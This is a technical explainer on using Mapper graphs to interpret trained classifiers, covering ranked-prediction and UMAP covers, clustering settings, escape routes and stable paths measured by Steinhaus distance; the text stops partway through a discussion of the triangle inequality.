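# Explaining a classifier with Mapper graphs and paths between groups of inputs

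## What a Mapper graph is and what it can explain about a classifier

Mapper is an algorithm that summarises a dataset as a graph. Each node is a cluster of similar data points, and an edge joins two nodes whenever their clusters share points. The algorithm belongs to topological data analysis, a branch of applied mathematics that studies the overall shape of data (how many separate pieces it has, where it branches, whether it forms a loop) and puts less weight on exact distances.

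People first used Mapper to explore raw data. It can also help explain a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. People use it this way to find out which inputs the model treats as alike and what lies between two groups of inputs that it separates.

Suppose a model sorts small photographs of clothing and gets nine out of ten right. That accuracy figure doesn't show which sneakers the model came close to labeling "ankle boot", or whether those sneakers have anything visible in common. A Mapper graph groups inputs like these into a few nodes, and a path through the graph gives a series of real photographs, leading from typical sneakers to typical ankle boots, that a person can inspect.

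Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced the Mapper algorithm at a computer-graphics symposium in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (2007). In one trial, they applied it to measurements of 145 people from a Stanford diabetes study, and the graph had two branches that matched the two main types of the disease. Saul and Arendt built a Mapper graph from a classifier of leaf species and traced paths through the graph in *Machine Learning Explanations* (2018). The preprint *Jaccard Filtration and Stable Paths in the Mapper* (Arendt, Broussard and colleagues, 2019) developed a theory of stable paths, in which even the weakest edge joins nodes with substantial overlap. The peer-reviewed version, *Steinhaus Filtration and Stable Paths in the Mapper*, appeared at the Symposium on Computational Geometry in 2025.

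### What a classifier provides

For each input, a typical classifier computes a probability for every class, and these probabilities add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction, which is usually all that a user sees. Suppose one photograph gets 0.97 for sneaker, while another gets 0.50 for sneaker and 0.45 for ankle boot. The classifier labels both "sneaker", but a small change to the second photograph could change its label to "ankle boot". Comparing all the probabilities, rather than only the predicted classes, shows in much more detail which inputs the model treats as alike.

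With a neural network, we can also compare activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from what it receives. The activations at the hidden layers, which come before the output, are the model's internal representations of the input. If each layer feeds only the next, the network processes two photographs identically after any layer where their activations are identical, however different the photographs look.

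Saul and Arendt worked from the classifier's outputs, as did the later papers on stable paths. Their classifiers were logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the input's features for each class and convert the sums into probabilities. A logistic regression has no hidden layers, and an analyst can inspect its weights directly, so these demonstrations show how the method works on a fairly transparent model and are weaker evidence about deep networks. Arendt and colleagues point to a similar approach by Rathore and co-workers, who used Mapper to explore the activations of deep-learning models.

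### Model induction

Model induction means explaining a trained model using only its inputs and outputs. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, uses the term for techniques that experiment with any model "as a black box" to infer an approximate model that people can understand. The call also describes two other strategies, changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features and choosing kinds of model with a readable structure from the start. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gave much the same definition in 2019, two years after the programme began.

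Model induction is attractive because it can apply to almost any classifier, but its explanation may be wrong about how the classifier works. The programme's manager acknowledged to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the inferred model might not be the exact algorithm in the black box.

Arendt and colleagues call their use of Mapper a method of model induction, which they use to characterise how the feature space (what goes into the model) relates to the prediction space (what comes out). The label partly fits, because the method needs only the original data and the predicted probabilities for each input. But a Mapper graph makes no predictions, so it can't be put through the obvious test of an approximate model, which is to run it on new inputs and count how often it agrees with the classifier. DARPA also describes model induction as experimenting on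 the model, whereas Mapper organises inputs that have already been collected. If the collection contains no high-cut sneakers, the graph can't show how the classifier would treat them.

Building a Mapper graph from hidden layers requires access to the model's internals, so it is not model induction in the strict sense. The graph is constructed the same way with or without that access.

### The four steps

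Mapper starts with a lens, a function that assigns each data point a value or a short list of values. Singh and colleagues called it a filter function, and both names are still used. The lens can be almost any function, such as the height of a point, the density of the data around it, or the probabilities that a classifier predicts for it. The analyst chooses the lens based on what the graph should show, and Singh and colleagues warned that the result depends heavily on this choice.

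Next the analyst chooses a cover of the lens values, which is a collection of overlapping sets that together contain all of them. When the lens gives a single number, the cover is usually a row of overlapping intervals, and the analyst chooses their length and the percentage by which neighbours overlap. For each interval, Mapper collects the data points whose lens values fall inside it. A point whose value falls in an overlap goes into two collections.

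The third step is to cluster the points within each collection separately, using any clustering algorithm. Mapper normally measures distances between points in the original data, because two points can have the same lens value and still be very different. According to the documentation of KeplerMapper, an open-source implementation, one can also cluster on the lens values themselves, but that loses whatever information the lens left out.

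The clusters form a new cover, this time of the data. The last step takes the nerve of that cover by drawing one node per cluster and joining two nodes when their clusters share at least one point.

Let *X* be the data, *f*: *X* → *Y* the lens, and *U* = {*U*₁, *U*₂, …} a cover of the lens values in *Y*. The sets *f*⁻¹(*U*ᵢ) are the collections of the second step, and together they cover *X*. Splitting each of them into clusters gives a finer cover, *f*\*(*U*), and Mapper's output is the nerve of *f*\*(*U*). A full nerve also has a triangle wherever three clusters share a point, a tetrahedron wherever four do, and so on, which makes it a simplicial complex. A Mapper graph keeps only the nodes and edges, which are enough for tracing paths.

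### A worked example: twelve points on a circle

In a simple example, 12 points lie on a circle of radius 1, one every 30 degrees, starting from the rightmost point at 0 degrees. The lens is height, so a point at angle θ gets the value sin θ. The heights are 0, ±0.5, ±0.87 and ±1, and the intervals [−1, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.6] and [0.4, 1] cover them. For the clustering, two points get a link if they are closer than 0.6, and points connected by a chain of links form a cluster. Neighbours on the circle are about 0.52 apart and the next-nearest points are 1 apart, so only neighbours get links.

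| Heights | Points in the interval (degrees) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 1] | 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 | Top: all five points |
| [−0.6, 0.6] | 330, 0, 30, 150, 180, 210 | Right: 330, 0, 30. Left: 150, 180, 210 |
| [−1, −0.4] | 210, 240, 270, 300, 330 | Bottom: all five points |

The middle interval contains six points of similar height, three on the right side of the circle and three on the left, with a wide gap between them. Clustering separates them into two groups, which brings the total to four nodes.

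An edge joins two nodes when their clusters share a point. The point at 30 degrees has height 0.5, which lies in both [0.4, 1] and [−0.6, 0.6], so it belongs to Top and Right and joins them. The point at 150 degrees joins Top to Left, the one at 210 degrees joins Left to Bottom, and the one at 330 degrees joins Bottom to Right. The graph reduces the twelve points to four nodes, and its four edges form a loop that preserves the hole in the middle.

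Without the clustering step, the six middle points would form a single node, and the graph would be a chain of three nodes with no loop. The linking distance doesn't matter much here, since any value between about 0.52 and 1.73 gives the same graph. The overlap matters a good deal. If the outer intervals are shrunk to [−1, −0.55] and [0.55, 1], they still overlap the middle one, but no data point has a height in the overlap, so the graph splits into four unconnected nodes.

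The edges in this example are also fragile, because each depends on a single shared point. Deleting the point at 30 degrees removes the edge between Top and Right and turns the loop into a chain of four nodes. The shortest route from Top to Right then grows from one step to three, passing through Left and Bottom. In a real dataset, a single odd photograph can create a similar short cut between two large clusters. This sort of problem led Arendt and colleagues to look for stable paths.

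### From the circle to a classifier

When the data are photographs and the lens is the classifier's predicted probabilities, photographs in the same node have similar probabilities and were also grouped as similar inputs by the clustering algorithm. This grouping depends on how the analyst measures distance between photographs, and the differences that measure picks up may not affect the classifier. Two photographs in the same node are therefore a reasonable example of inputs that the model treats as alike. Two photographs in different nodes are harder to interpret, because the clustering algorithm may have separated them even though the model gave them the same probabilities. A reader needs to check the probabilities before treating a gap in the graph as a distinction that the model makes.

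An edge means that some photographs belong to both clusters, so we can look at examples of the in-between case. Saul and Arendt found several such borders in a graph of Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small clothing images in ten classes. Sneakers, ankle boots and sandals formed closely linked regions, well apart from the shirts and jackets. Dresses and trousers met in a region where the model confused them, and Saul and Arendt attributed this to rompers and overalls. They took these fairly unsurprising results as a sign that the model was confusing the same things people would.

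Analysts usually colour each node of a Mapper graph by its most common class, as Saul and Arendt did, so a node coloured as sneakers may still contain many sandals. The number of steps between two nodes is also an unreliable measure of distance. Singh and colleagues say that Mapper preserves nearness but may distort large distances. Cutting the lens values into smaller intervals also usually puts more nodes between the same two groups, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

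A path through the graph is a sequence of nodes in which each shares inputs with the next, so it gives a series of real examples between two groups. *Explainable Machine Learning with Ranked Prediction Covers and Escape Routes*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the US government laboratory where Saul and Arendt did this work, says that such paths explain how realistic modifications to an input affect the classifier's predictions. That seems a little too strong, because the photographs along a path show different objects, not modified versions of the same one. If shoes get taller from one node to the next, they may also get darker or acquire heels, and the path alone cannot show which difference changed the probabilities. The path offers a hypothesis about what the classifier responds to, in a form that a non-specialist can see, but someone would still have to test it by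 changing one thing at a time.

Three intervals were enough to cover the circle because height is one number. But a classifier with ten classes produces ten numbers for every input, and a grid of overlapping boxes in ten dimensions is far too large to use. For the leaf classifier, Saul and Arendt instead used a ranked-prediction cover, which groups inputs by which class the model ranks first, second, third and so on.

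## Building the graph from the classifier's outputs

To build a Mapper graph of a classifier, an analyst must choose which inputs to include, which of the classifier's outputs to use as the lens, how to cover the lens values and how to cluster. The cover is the hardest of these choices, and Saul and Arendt handled it differently for their leaf and clothing datasets.

### Which inputs to include

When a user supplies an input, PNNL's software recommends similar training examples, some from the same class and some from other classes. Training examples are a sensible choice because the model learned from them and they already have labels. Arendt and colleagues also seem to have used training images for their clothing graph. In their preprint, they estimate 37.5 images per cell for a grid of 1,600 cells, which makes 60,000 images, the size of their training set.

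Because a model is trained on the correct labels, a flexible one, such as a deep network, can fit its training images so closely that it gives nearly all of them a probability close to 1 for the correct class. A graph built from these outputs shows few borders between classes and few of the mistakes that the model would make on new images.

The analyst can avoid this by building the graph from held-out inputs, which aren't used in training. In *G-Mapper*, Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and built their graph from the 10,000 test images. The drawback is that fewer images are available for the graph. Cross-validation is a possible compromise. The analyst trains five copies of the model, each on a different four fifths of the data, and uses each copy to predict the fifth left out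 of its training. Every input then gets a held-out prediction, but the graph describes a mixture of five slightly different models.

### Probabilities or raw scores

Like logistic regression, most classifiers convert a raw score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number, into a probability. The usual conversion is the softmax function. If the scores are *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, the probability of class *i* is

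*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₘ)).

Saul and Arendt mention using either probabilities or raw scores, which they call "decision functions", for the lens. They used probabilities for the leaves. For the clothing, they write that they reduced the model's "decision boundary" to two dimensions, which could mean either the probabilities or the raw scores.

The choice between probabilities and raw scores affects how far apart the confident inputs are. Suppose a model gives one photograph 0.99 for sneaker and 0.01 for ankle boot, and another 0.9999 and 0.0001. The probabilities differ by less than 0.01, so most grids would put the photographs in the same cell. But the gap between the raw sneaker and boot scores is 4.6 for the first photograph and 9.2 for the second. Probabilities are likely the better lens for finding where a model is unsure, and raw scores may help when it is confident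 about nearly everything.

Adding the same amount to all of an input's raw scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, so two inputs can be far apart in raw scores even though the model gives them identical probabilities. Subtracting each input's average score from its raw scores before measuring distances solves this.

### Why a grid fails with ten classes

A grid with ten intervals per dimension has 100 cells if the lens is two-dimensional, but ten billion if the lens has one dimension for each of ten classes. Saul and Arendt call the larger grid computationally intractable.

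Most of the ten billion cells must be empty, though, because an input's probabilities have to add up to one. No input can have three classes above 0.9, for example. If the intervals don't overlap, only about 92,000 cells can contain a prediction, not counting cells that the possible predictions touch only at a corner. A program could skip the rest.

But even 92,000 cells are too many. Fashion-MNIST's 70,000 images would average less than one per possible cell, and confident predictions would fall into a few of them. Overlapping the intervals doesn't help much. With 50% overlap, a value away from the ends of its range lies in two intervals, so an input can fall into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. The graph would have a huge number of tiny nodes, many containing the same few images.

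### The ranked-prediction cover

Saul and Arendt's solution for the leaves was to replace the grid with sets based on rank. For a classifier with *m* classes, the analyst chooses how many ranks *p* to use, and the cover has *m* × *p* sets, one for each combination of a class and a rank. Ten classes and three ranks give 30 sets. An input belongs to the set *C*(*i*, *j*) if

- class *i* is its *j*-th most probable class, and
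- the probability of class *i* is greater than 1/*m*.

The threshold 1/*m* is the probability that each class would get if the model rated all classes equally likely. It excludes classes that rank second or third without exceeding this probability. The top class exceeds 1/*m* unless all the probabilities are equal, so every input belongs to at least one set except in that case.

Suppose a ten-class model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.45 for sneaker, 0.25 for ankle boot and 0.15 for sandal, with every other class below the threshold of 0.1. With three ranks, the photograph joins *C*(sneaker, 1), *C*(ankle boot, 2) and *C*(sandal, 3). If the sandal probability were 0.08, the photograph would join only the first two.

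Mapper then clusters the photographs within each set. Our photograph belongs to one cluster in each of its three sets. These clusters are nodes in the graph, and because they share the photograph, three edges connect them, one for each pair.

Clustering divides a set into groups with no members in common, so two nodes from the same set never share an input. Every edge therefore comes from an input that belongs to at least two sets, which means at least two classes have probabilities above 1/*m*. With ten classes, an input whose top probability is 0.9 or more can't create an edge, because the other nine classes have at most 0.1 in total.

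A very confident model therefore produces a graph made mostly of isolated nodes. Saul and Arendt kept only the largest connected component of their leaf graph and report that everything they dropped was an isolated node. Dropping these nodes makes the graph tidier, but anyone who does it should count the inputs removed, since they may include a large share of those the model classifies confidently.

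The number of classes also affects how much the cover's sets overlap. With 1,000 classes the threshold falls to 0.001, and an input with a top probability of 0.99 can still have several other classes above the threshold. With two classes the threshold is 0.5, and two probabilities can't both be above that, so the cover never produces an edge. Saul and Arendt always used 1/*m*, but an analyst with a two-class or very confident model would need a lower threshold. A threshold that is too low brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because the order of the classes means very little when their probabilities are all close to zero.

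Using ranks can also separate photographs that the model scores almost identically, and lowering the threshold doesn't fix this. Suppose one photograph gets 0.46 for sneaker and 0.44 for ankle boot, another gets 0.44 for sneaker and 0.46 for ankle boot, and no other class passes the threshold. The first belongs to *C*(sneaker, 1) and *C*(ankle boot, 2), while the second belongs to *C*(ankle boot, 1) and *C*(sneaker, 2), so they can't share a node.

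If all the doubtful photographs were like these two, the graph would have no path from *C*(sneaker, 1) to *C*(ankle boot, 1). Any path between them requires some photographs for which a third class also passes the threshold. For example, a sneaker with sandal in second place and a boot with sandal in second place can both fall into the same node of *C*(sandal, 2). The cover doesn't allow a direct route, but a reader could easily take the path through this node to mean that sandals lie between sneakers and boots for the model.

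Using one set per class and ignoring rank would avoid this, since both photographs would belong to both the sneaker set and the ankle boot set. But each set would then mix inputs that the model assigns to that class with inputs for which the class is only the runner-up.

The ranks also don't show how far a probability is above the threshold. A photograph with a probability of 0.99 for sneaker and one with 0.35 can both belong to *C*(sneaker, 1), and if they look alike, the clustering may put them in the same node. With this cover, photographs in the same node have the same class at the same rank, but not necessarily similar probabilities.

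In *Machine Learning Model Explanation Apparatus and Methods*, a granted US patent (number 11,797,881), Shaw and Arendt say that their approach differs from ordinary Mapper in using a cover designed for classifier predictions, and that this cover scales to many classes. According to the US Energy Department's record, the patent belongs to Battelle Memorial Institute, which operates PNNL. The abstract in that record is much broader and doesn't mention Mapper. It describes a device that links an input to training examples, separates them by relevance, and shows the user the more relevant ones as evidence for the classification. The patent's claims determine what it protects, so a company that wants to use the cover would need to read them rather than rely on the abstract. PNNL offers the technology for licensing.

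### Reducing the probabilities to two dimensions

The other solution keeps the grid but reduces the lens to two dimensions. Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) is a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. It finds each point's nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together, although it can distort larger distances. An analyst can apply UMAP to the classifier's ten probabilities, use the resulting two coordinates as the lens, and cover the plane with overlapping squares.

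Saul and Arendt did this for their clothing graph, with a 30 by 30 grid and 50% overlap. Arendt and colleagues used a 40 by 40 grid with the same overlap and left UMAP's other settings at their defaults. They think any other density-based method of reducing dimensions would work, because such methods tend to preserve local relationships.

Unlike the ranked-prediction cover, the grid can connect inputs that the model is sure about. Two sneakers with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 may lie close together on the plane and fall into the same overlapping cells, whether or not any other class reaches 0.1. The grid also works for a classifier with two classes, but reducing the probabilities is then unnecessary, because they add up to one and either is already a one-dimensional lens. However, the plane's coordinates have no meaning of their own. Anyone can look up why an input belongs to *C*(sandal,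 3), whereas its position on a UMAP plane depends on all the other inputs and on the settings.

In their preprint, Arendt and colleagues say that the number of cells should grow with the number of inputs. They estimate 60,000 / 1,600 = 37.5 images per cell, which they consider a manageable number to look at. This calculation leaves out the overlap. With 50% overlap, an image away from the edge of the grid lies in two intervals horizontally and two vertically, so it is counted in four cells.

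More generally, if neighbouring intervals share a fraction *g* of their length (with *g* at most one half), an image falls into an average of 1/(1 − *g*)² cells. The table applies this to 60,000 images and a 40 by 40 grid, assuming the images are spread evenly and ignoring the edges.

| Overlap | Average cells per image | Images in more than one cell | Average images per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | 37.5 |
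| 20% | 1.56 | 44% | 59 |
| One third | 2.25 | 75% | 84 |
| 50% | 4 | 100% | 150 |

UMAP usually places images in dense groups with empty space around them, so many cells are empty. If only 400 of the 1,600 cells were occupied, the average at 50% overlap would be 600 images per occupied cell. Clustering then splits some cells into several nodes, so 37.5 is a poor guide to the number of images in a node. The 2025 version of the paper keeps the grid settings but omits this calculation.

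The table also shows why overlap strongly affects the edges. Without overlap, no image belongs to two cells, so the graph has no edges. At 50% overlap, an image in four cells can belong to four nodes and create six edges by itself. Arendt and colleagues chose more overlap than is usual because they planned to filter out weak connections later by looking for stable paths. Someone who only wants to look at the graph might prefer less overlap.

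### Choosing a distance and a clustering method

The clustering step needs a measure of how different two inputs are. For photographs, the simplest choice is to treat the pixel values as coordinates and take the straight-line distance. A dim copy of a photograph is then far from the original. For leaf shapes, Alvarado and colleagues used correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two lists of numbers. If this were applied to pixels, the dim copy would be at distance zero from the original, provided every pixel had been darkened by the same proportion. Which measure is better depends on whether brightness should count as a difference. KeplerMapper accepts both, as well as measures that violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third.

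Saul and Arendt used affinity propagation for their leaf graph. This algorithm picks some inputs as exemplars, or typical members, and assigns every other input to one of them. For each pair of inputs, it scores how well the second would serve as the first's exemplar and how much support the second has from other inputs. It updates both scores repeatedly until the choice of exemplars settles. Saul and Arendt set the damping factor to 0.5, so each update averages the old score with the new one to keep the scores from swinging back and forth.

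Affinity propagation determines the number of clusters automatically, which is convenient when there are dozens of sets to cluster. But it compares every pair of inputs, and 6,000 photographs make about 18 million pairs, so the method suits small datasets like the leaves better than large ones.

Arendt and colleagues used DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions. Its two settings are a distance ε and a minimum number of inputs. An input is a core point if at least that many inputs are within ε of it. DBSCAN joins core points within ε of each other into one cluster, adds any other inputs within ε of a core point, and labels the rest as noise. Alvarado and colleagues explain that DBSCAN is popular for Mapper because it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can find clusters of any shape. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis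 Technique* (2025) lists DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step, as the two most common choices.

DBSCAN's treatment of noise matters a lot when the purpose is to explain a classifier. Alvarado and colleagues remove the noise points because they want the overall structure of the data. But a user may want an explanation for an odd-looking shoe, and if DBSCAN discards it as noise in every cell, it won't appear in the graph. Affinity propagation assigns every input to a node, even if the input is that node's only member.

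The distance ε also has to match the scale of the data. Suppose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and ε is 0.5. Two photographs that differ by one brightness level in one pixel are a distance of 1 apart, so DBSCAN would link only identical photographs. Arendt and colleagues used the default settings, which may or may not have suited their images. An analyst with different data should at least check how many inputs DBSCAN labels as noise.

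The clustering also limits how fine the grid can be. Smaller cells normally produce more nodes, but cells that are too small contain too few images to cluster. A 200 by 200 grid would have 40,000 cells, and with 50% overlap, 60,000 evenly spread images would give only about six per cell. If DBSCAN needs five neighbours to form a cluster, many cells would produce no node, and the graph would start to lose inputs and break into disconnected pieces.

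### Choosing the settings automatically

Most people choose these settings by trial and error, as Carrière acknowledges in *Topological exploratory data analysis* (2021). This is risky because an analyst who tries enough settings will eventually find a graph that agrees with what they already believed. In *Statistical Analysis and Parameter Selection for Mapper* (2017), Carrière, Michel and Oudot show branches and loops appearing and disappearing as the settings change, and develop a rule for choosing the settings from the data.

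Their rule uses the Reeb graph as its target. To build the Reeb graph of a continuous shape with a lens, one takes all the points with the same lens value, shrinks each connected piece of them to a single point, and repeats this for every value. For a circle with height as its lens, the Reeb graph is a loop. Mapper's graph approximates the Reeb graph, using intervals instead of single lens values and a sample of points instead of the whole shape.

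Carrière and colleagues cluster by linking any two points within a distance δ of each other. Their rule has three steps:

1. From *n* data points, take a subsample of about *n* / log *n* points (slightly fewer, in the exact formula). Set δ to the largest distance from any data point to the nearest point in the subsample.
2. Find *V*, the largest difference in lens value between any two data points within δ of each other.
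3. Choose an overlap *g* between one third and one half, and make the interval length *r* slightly larger than *V*/*g*.

The third step makes the overlap between neighbouring intervals, *gr*, slightly longer than *V*, so any two linked points share at least one interval. Carrière and colleagues prove that, if the points are independent samples from a smooth shape and there are enough of them, the resulting graph approaches the Reeb graph about as fast as any method could.

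For the twelve points on a circle from the previous section, the rule gives a subsample of about five points. If these include the points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, every other point is one step from the subsample, so δ is 0.52. The largest difference in height between neighbours is 0.5, and with *g* = 0.4 the intervals must be slightly longer than 1.25.

The rule allows the first and last intervals to have a different length, so the intervals can still be placed in different ways. The intervals [−1, −0.126], [−0.63, 0.63] and [0.126, 1] give the four-node loop again. But [−1, 0.26] and [−0.24, 1] also follow the rule closely and give only two nodes joined by one edge, with no loop. Twelve points are far too few for the mathematical guarantee to apply, and when data are scarce, the graph can still depend heavily on where the intervals are placed.

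A bigger limitation for explaining classifiers is that this rule works only for a lens with a single value and a row of equal intervals, so it can't set the threshold of a ranked-prediction cover or choose the cells of a UMAP grid. Carrière's slides list a later preprint on lenses with several values. An analyst interested in just two classes could apply the rule to a one-dimensional lens, such as the probability of sneaker minus the probability of ankle boot. Even then, the rule finds a good approximation to the Reeb graph, and nobody has shown that this graph best helps people understand a model.

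*A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) proposes measuring how unstable Mapper's output is at different settings, then working within a range where it is reliable.

### Intervals that adapt to the data

Intervals of equal length are a poor fit for many classifiers. If most inputs have a top probability above 0.95, most of them fall into the last one or two intervals. *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024) describes this problem for unevenly distributed data in general and offers intervals that each contain the same number of points. These can fail when several inputs have the same lens value, because two boundaries may then coincide. A very confident classifier could easily cause this by giving thousands of inputs a probability that the computer rounds to 1.

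*MAPLE* (2026), a method that uses Mapper to make predictions, also uses intervals with equal numbers of points and puts each point in at most two of them. For example, if ten points are sorted by lens value, and each interval contains four points and starts two points after the previous one, the intervals contain points 1–4, 3–6, 5–8 and 7–10.

Other methods also learn how many intervals to use. *Adaptive Covers of the Mapper Graph using Information Theory* (Chalapathi, 2021) starts with a few wide intervals and splits them when this improves a statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. G-Mapper, by Alvarado and colleagues, starts with a single interval and tests whether the lens values inside it follow a bell curve. If they don't, it fits two bell curves and splits the interval into two overlapping parts, one for each curve.

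On points sampled from a circle, with a threshold of 10, G-Mapper split the first interval because its test statistic was 32.09. The two halves scored 3.30 and 10.64, so G-Mapper split only the second and then stopped. The resulting three intervals gave the expected loop of four nodes.

They also tried G-Mapper on the CIFAR-10 test images, using the size of the network's activations as the lens. It chose 33 intervals, while the hand-tuned graph they compared it with had 70. Both graphs separated the ten classes and showed links between the same three pairs (cars and trucks, cats and dogs, and aeroplanes and birds). In their comparison, Chalapathi's method separated the classes but did not show these links.

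This is encouraging, but G-Mapper replaces one setting with another, a threshold that Alvarado and colleagues set between 1.35 and 15 depending on the dataset. They judged the results partly by how closely they resembled hand-tuned graphs. Two runs with the same settings can also differ, because the bell-curve fitting has a random start. And there is no obvious reason why the lens values of inputs that a classifier treats alike should follow a bell curve.

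### Software

The Python library KeplerMapper is the natural starting point for the UMAP-and-grid cover, since it produced both clothing graphs. Another Python library, giotto-tda, can make intervals with equal numbers of points. Chalapathi also lists Mapper Interactive and TDAview, two tools for exploring the finished graph on screen. Chalapathi's own open-source library builds adaptive covers and can export to Mapper Interactive. Alvarado and colleagues have released code for G-Mapper, and Arendt and colleagues have released code for their 2025 paper.

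According to its documentation, KeplerMapper supports only box-shaped cover sets, so an analyst who wants a ranked-prediction cover has to program that part, which isn't much work. The program sorts each input's probabilities, adds the input to the sets it qualifies for, and runs a standard clustering algorithm on each set. It then compares the members of every pair of clusters to find the edges.

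That last comparison is worth checking even in existing software, because Alvarado and colleagues found that the code for Chalapathi's adaptive method left out edges between nodes from non-neighbouring intervals, even when the nodes shared data points. Saving the list of inputs in each node is also useful, because finding a reliable path requires knowing how many inputs connected nodes share, and a drawing of the graph shows only that they are connected.

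## Finding a path between two groups of inputs

To find a path through a Mapper graph, an analyst has to decide where it starts and ends, and then which of the many possible routes to prefer.

### Choosing the two ends

For a question about two classes, the analyst picks one node from each class's region. Arendt and colleagues chose a node containing mostly sneakers and one containing mostly ankle boots to see where their clothing model confuses the two. A region can contain dozens of nodes, and they give no rule for choosing among them.

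The choice of end nodes affects how much of the transition the path covers. If the two regions touch, the closest pair of nodes is only one edge apart, and the path shows only the border. To see the whole change from typical sneakers to typical boots, the analyst needs ends that lie well inside each region, such as the nodes with the highest average probability for each class. It is also safer to choose a rule like this before looking at any paths, because the analyst may otherwise be tempted to keep trying pairs of nodes until a path looks convincing.

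A path for a single input starts at a node that contains it. Because the cover's sets overlap, an input often belongs to several nodes, and the paths from those nodes may differ. One solution is to add a temporary node, link it to every node that contains the input, and start the search there.

Sometimes the two ends lie in separate pieces of the graph, so no path exists. This doesn't prove that the model separates the two groups sharply, because the dataset may lack in-between examples or the cover may fail to connect them.

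### Escape routes

A user often has one puzzling input and no target group in mind. For this case, Saul and Arendt devised the escape route, a short path from a node in one class's region to a node containing no inputs of that class.

1. Mark every node that contains at least one sneaker, going by the true labels. These nodes form the starting region.
2. From the node that holds the photograph, find the shortest path to every other node, counting edges. A breadth-first search does this by visiting all the nodes one edge away, then all those two edges away, and so on. It records the node from which it first reached each new one, and these records form a tree of shortest paths.
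3. Follow each branch of the tree outwards and cut it off after the first node that contains no sneakers.
4. Discard any branch that never leaves the starting region. The remaining branches are the escape routes.

The tree usually leads to several classes, so the user finds out which ones are nearby without naming them first. In the leaf graph, the region of chestnut leaves had three neighbouring classes (saucer magnolia, primrose and hackberry), and an escape route could end in any of them.

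The starting region can be large, because a node with 50 sandals and one sneaker counts as part of the sneaker region. A single mislabelled photograph can therefore make a route longer. Saul and Arendt also describe the route as starting in a region "dominated by one class", which suggests a stricter majority rule. One of their own routes passes through primrose nodes and then back into nodes with chestnuts, so they apparently didn't always cut the tree at the first node without a chestnut. Anyone who implements the method should choose one rule and state it. For example, requiring sneakers to make up at least a tenth of a node would stop one odd photograph from extending the region.

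If two routes to the same node are equally short, the search keeps the one it finds first, which may depend only on the order in which the program stores the edges. A user who sees one route should know whether others were just as short.

### Why the shortest path can mislead

A search that counts edges gives them all the same weight, even if one edge exists because two nodes share a single photograph and another because two nodes share a hundred.

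In the earlier example of points on a circle, deleting one point lengthened a route from one step to three. Arendt and colleagues give a similar example with seven overlapping sets in a ring, where removing one point increases the path between two neighbours from one edge to six.

A search for short paths also tends to select fragile edges like these, because an accidental link between two distant parts of the graph is a shortcut. Even if only one edge in a hundred is accidental, a much larger share of the shortest paths may include one.

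### Measuring overlap with the Steinhaus distance

To tell strong edges from weak ones, Arendt and colleagues give each edge a weight based on how much its two nodes overlap. The Steinhaus distance between nodes *A* and *B* is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − *μ*(*A* ∩ *B*) / *μ*(*A* ∪ *B*).

Here *A* ∩ *B* contains the inputs that belong to both nodes, and *A* ∪ *B* contains those that belong to at least one. The measure *μ* assigns a size to each set. The simplest measure counts the inputs, which gives the Jaccard distance. An analyst could instead give more weight to inputs that are common in practice but rare in the dataset.

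The distance is 0 when two nodes have exactly the same members and 1 when they have none in common. Since an edge requires at least one shared input, every edge has a distance below 1, and a weak edge has a distance close to 1. (Both versions of the paper say that shortest paths could have "low Steinhaus distance" and so might be noise. By the paper's own definition, this must mean low overlap and therefore a high distance.)

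Suppose two nodes contain 20 photographs each and share one. Together they contain 39 different photographs, so the distance is 1 − 1/39 = 0.974. If they share five, the distance falls to 1 − 5/35 = 0.857. If they share ten, it falls to 1 − 10/30 = 0.667.

Dividing by the size of the union adjusts for node size. Arendt and colleagues contrast this with S-paths, an earlier idea without this adjustment. Two nodes of 1,000 photographs that share 50 have a distance of 0.974, while two nodes of ten that share five have a distance of 0.667. The large nodes have the stronger link by raw count, but the small ones are closer by Steinhaus distance because half of each small node's members also belong to the other.

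The distance doesn't show how many inputs two nodes share. The large nodes that share 50 photographs have the same distance as the nodes of 20 that share one. Deleting one photograph could remove the edge between the small nodes but would barely affect the edge between the large ones. The number of shared inputs is therefore worth recording along with the distance.

The Steinhaus distance can also make links look weak when nodes differ in size. If a node of ten photographs lies entirely inside a node of 200, the distance between them is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller node instead would give a distance of 0. Neither answer is wrong, but the choice matters when nodes vary a lot in size.

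### Stable paths

Arendt and colleagues define a path's instability as the largest Steinhaus distance among its edges. A path is *ρ*-stable if none of its edges has a distance above *ρ*, so a lower *ρ* means a more stable path. The most stable path between two nodes is the one with the lowest instability, or the shortest such path if several tie.

Finding this path is a minimax problem, because the aim is to minimise the largest edge distance along the path. One simple method starts with only the nodes and adds the edges back in order of increasing distance until the two ends are connected. The distance of the last edge added is the lowest instability that any path between them can have. A breadth-first search over edges with at most this distance then finds a path with that instability and the fewest edges.

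It may seem more natural to add up the distances along a path, as a route planner adds up the lengths of roads. This doesn't work here, for a mathematical reason. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives two short proofs that the distance obeys the triangle inequality. For any three nodes,

*d*(*A*, *C*) ≤ *d*(*A*, *B*) + *d*(*B*, *C*).

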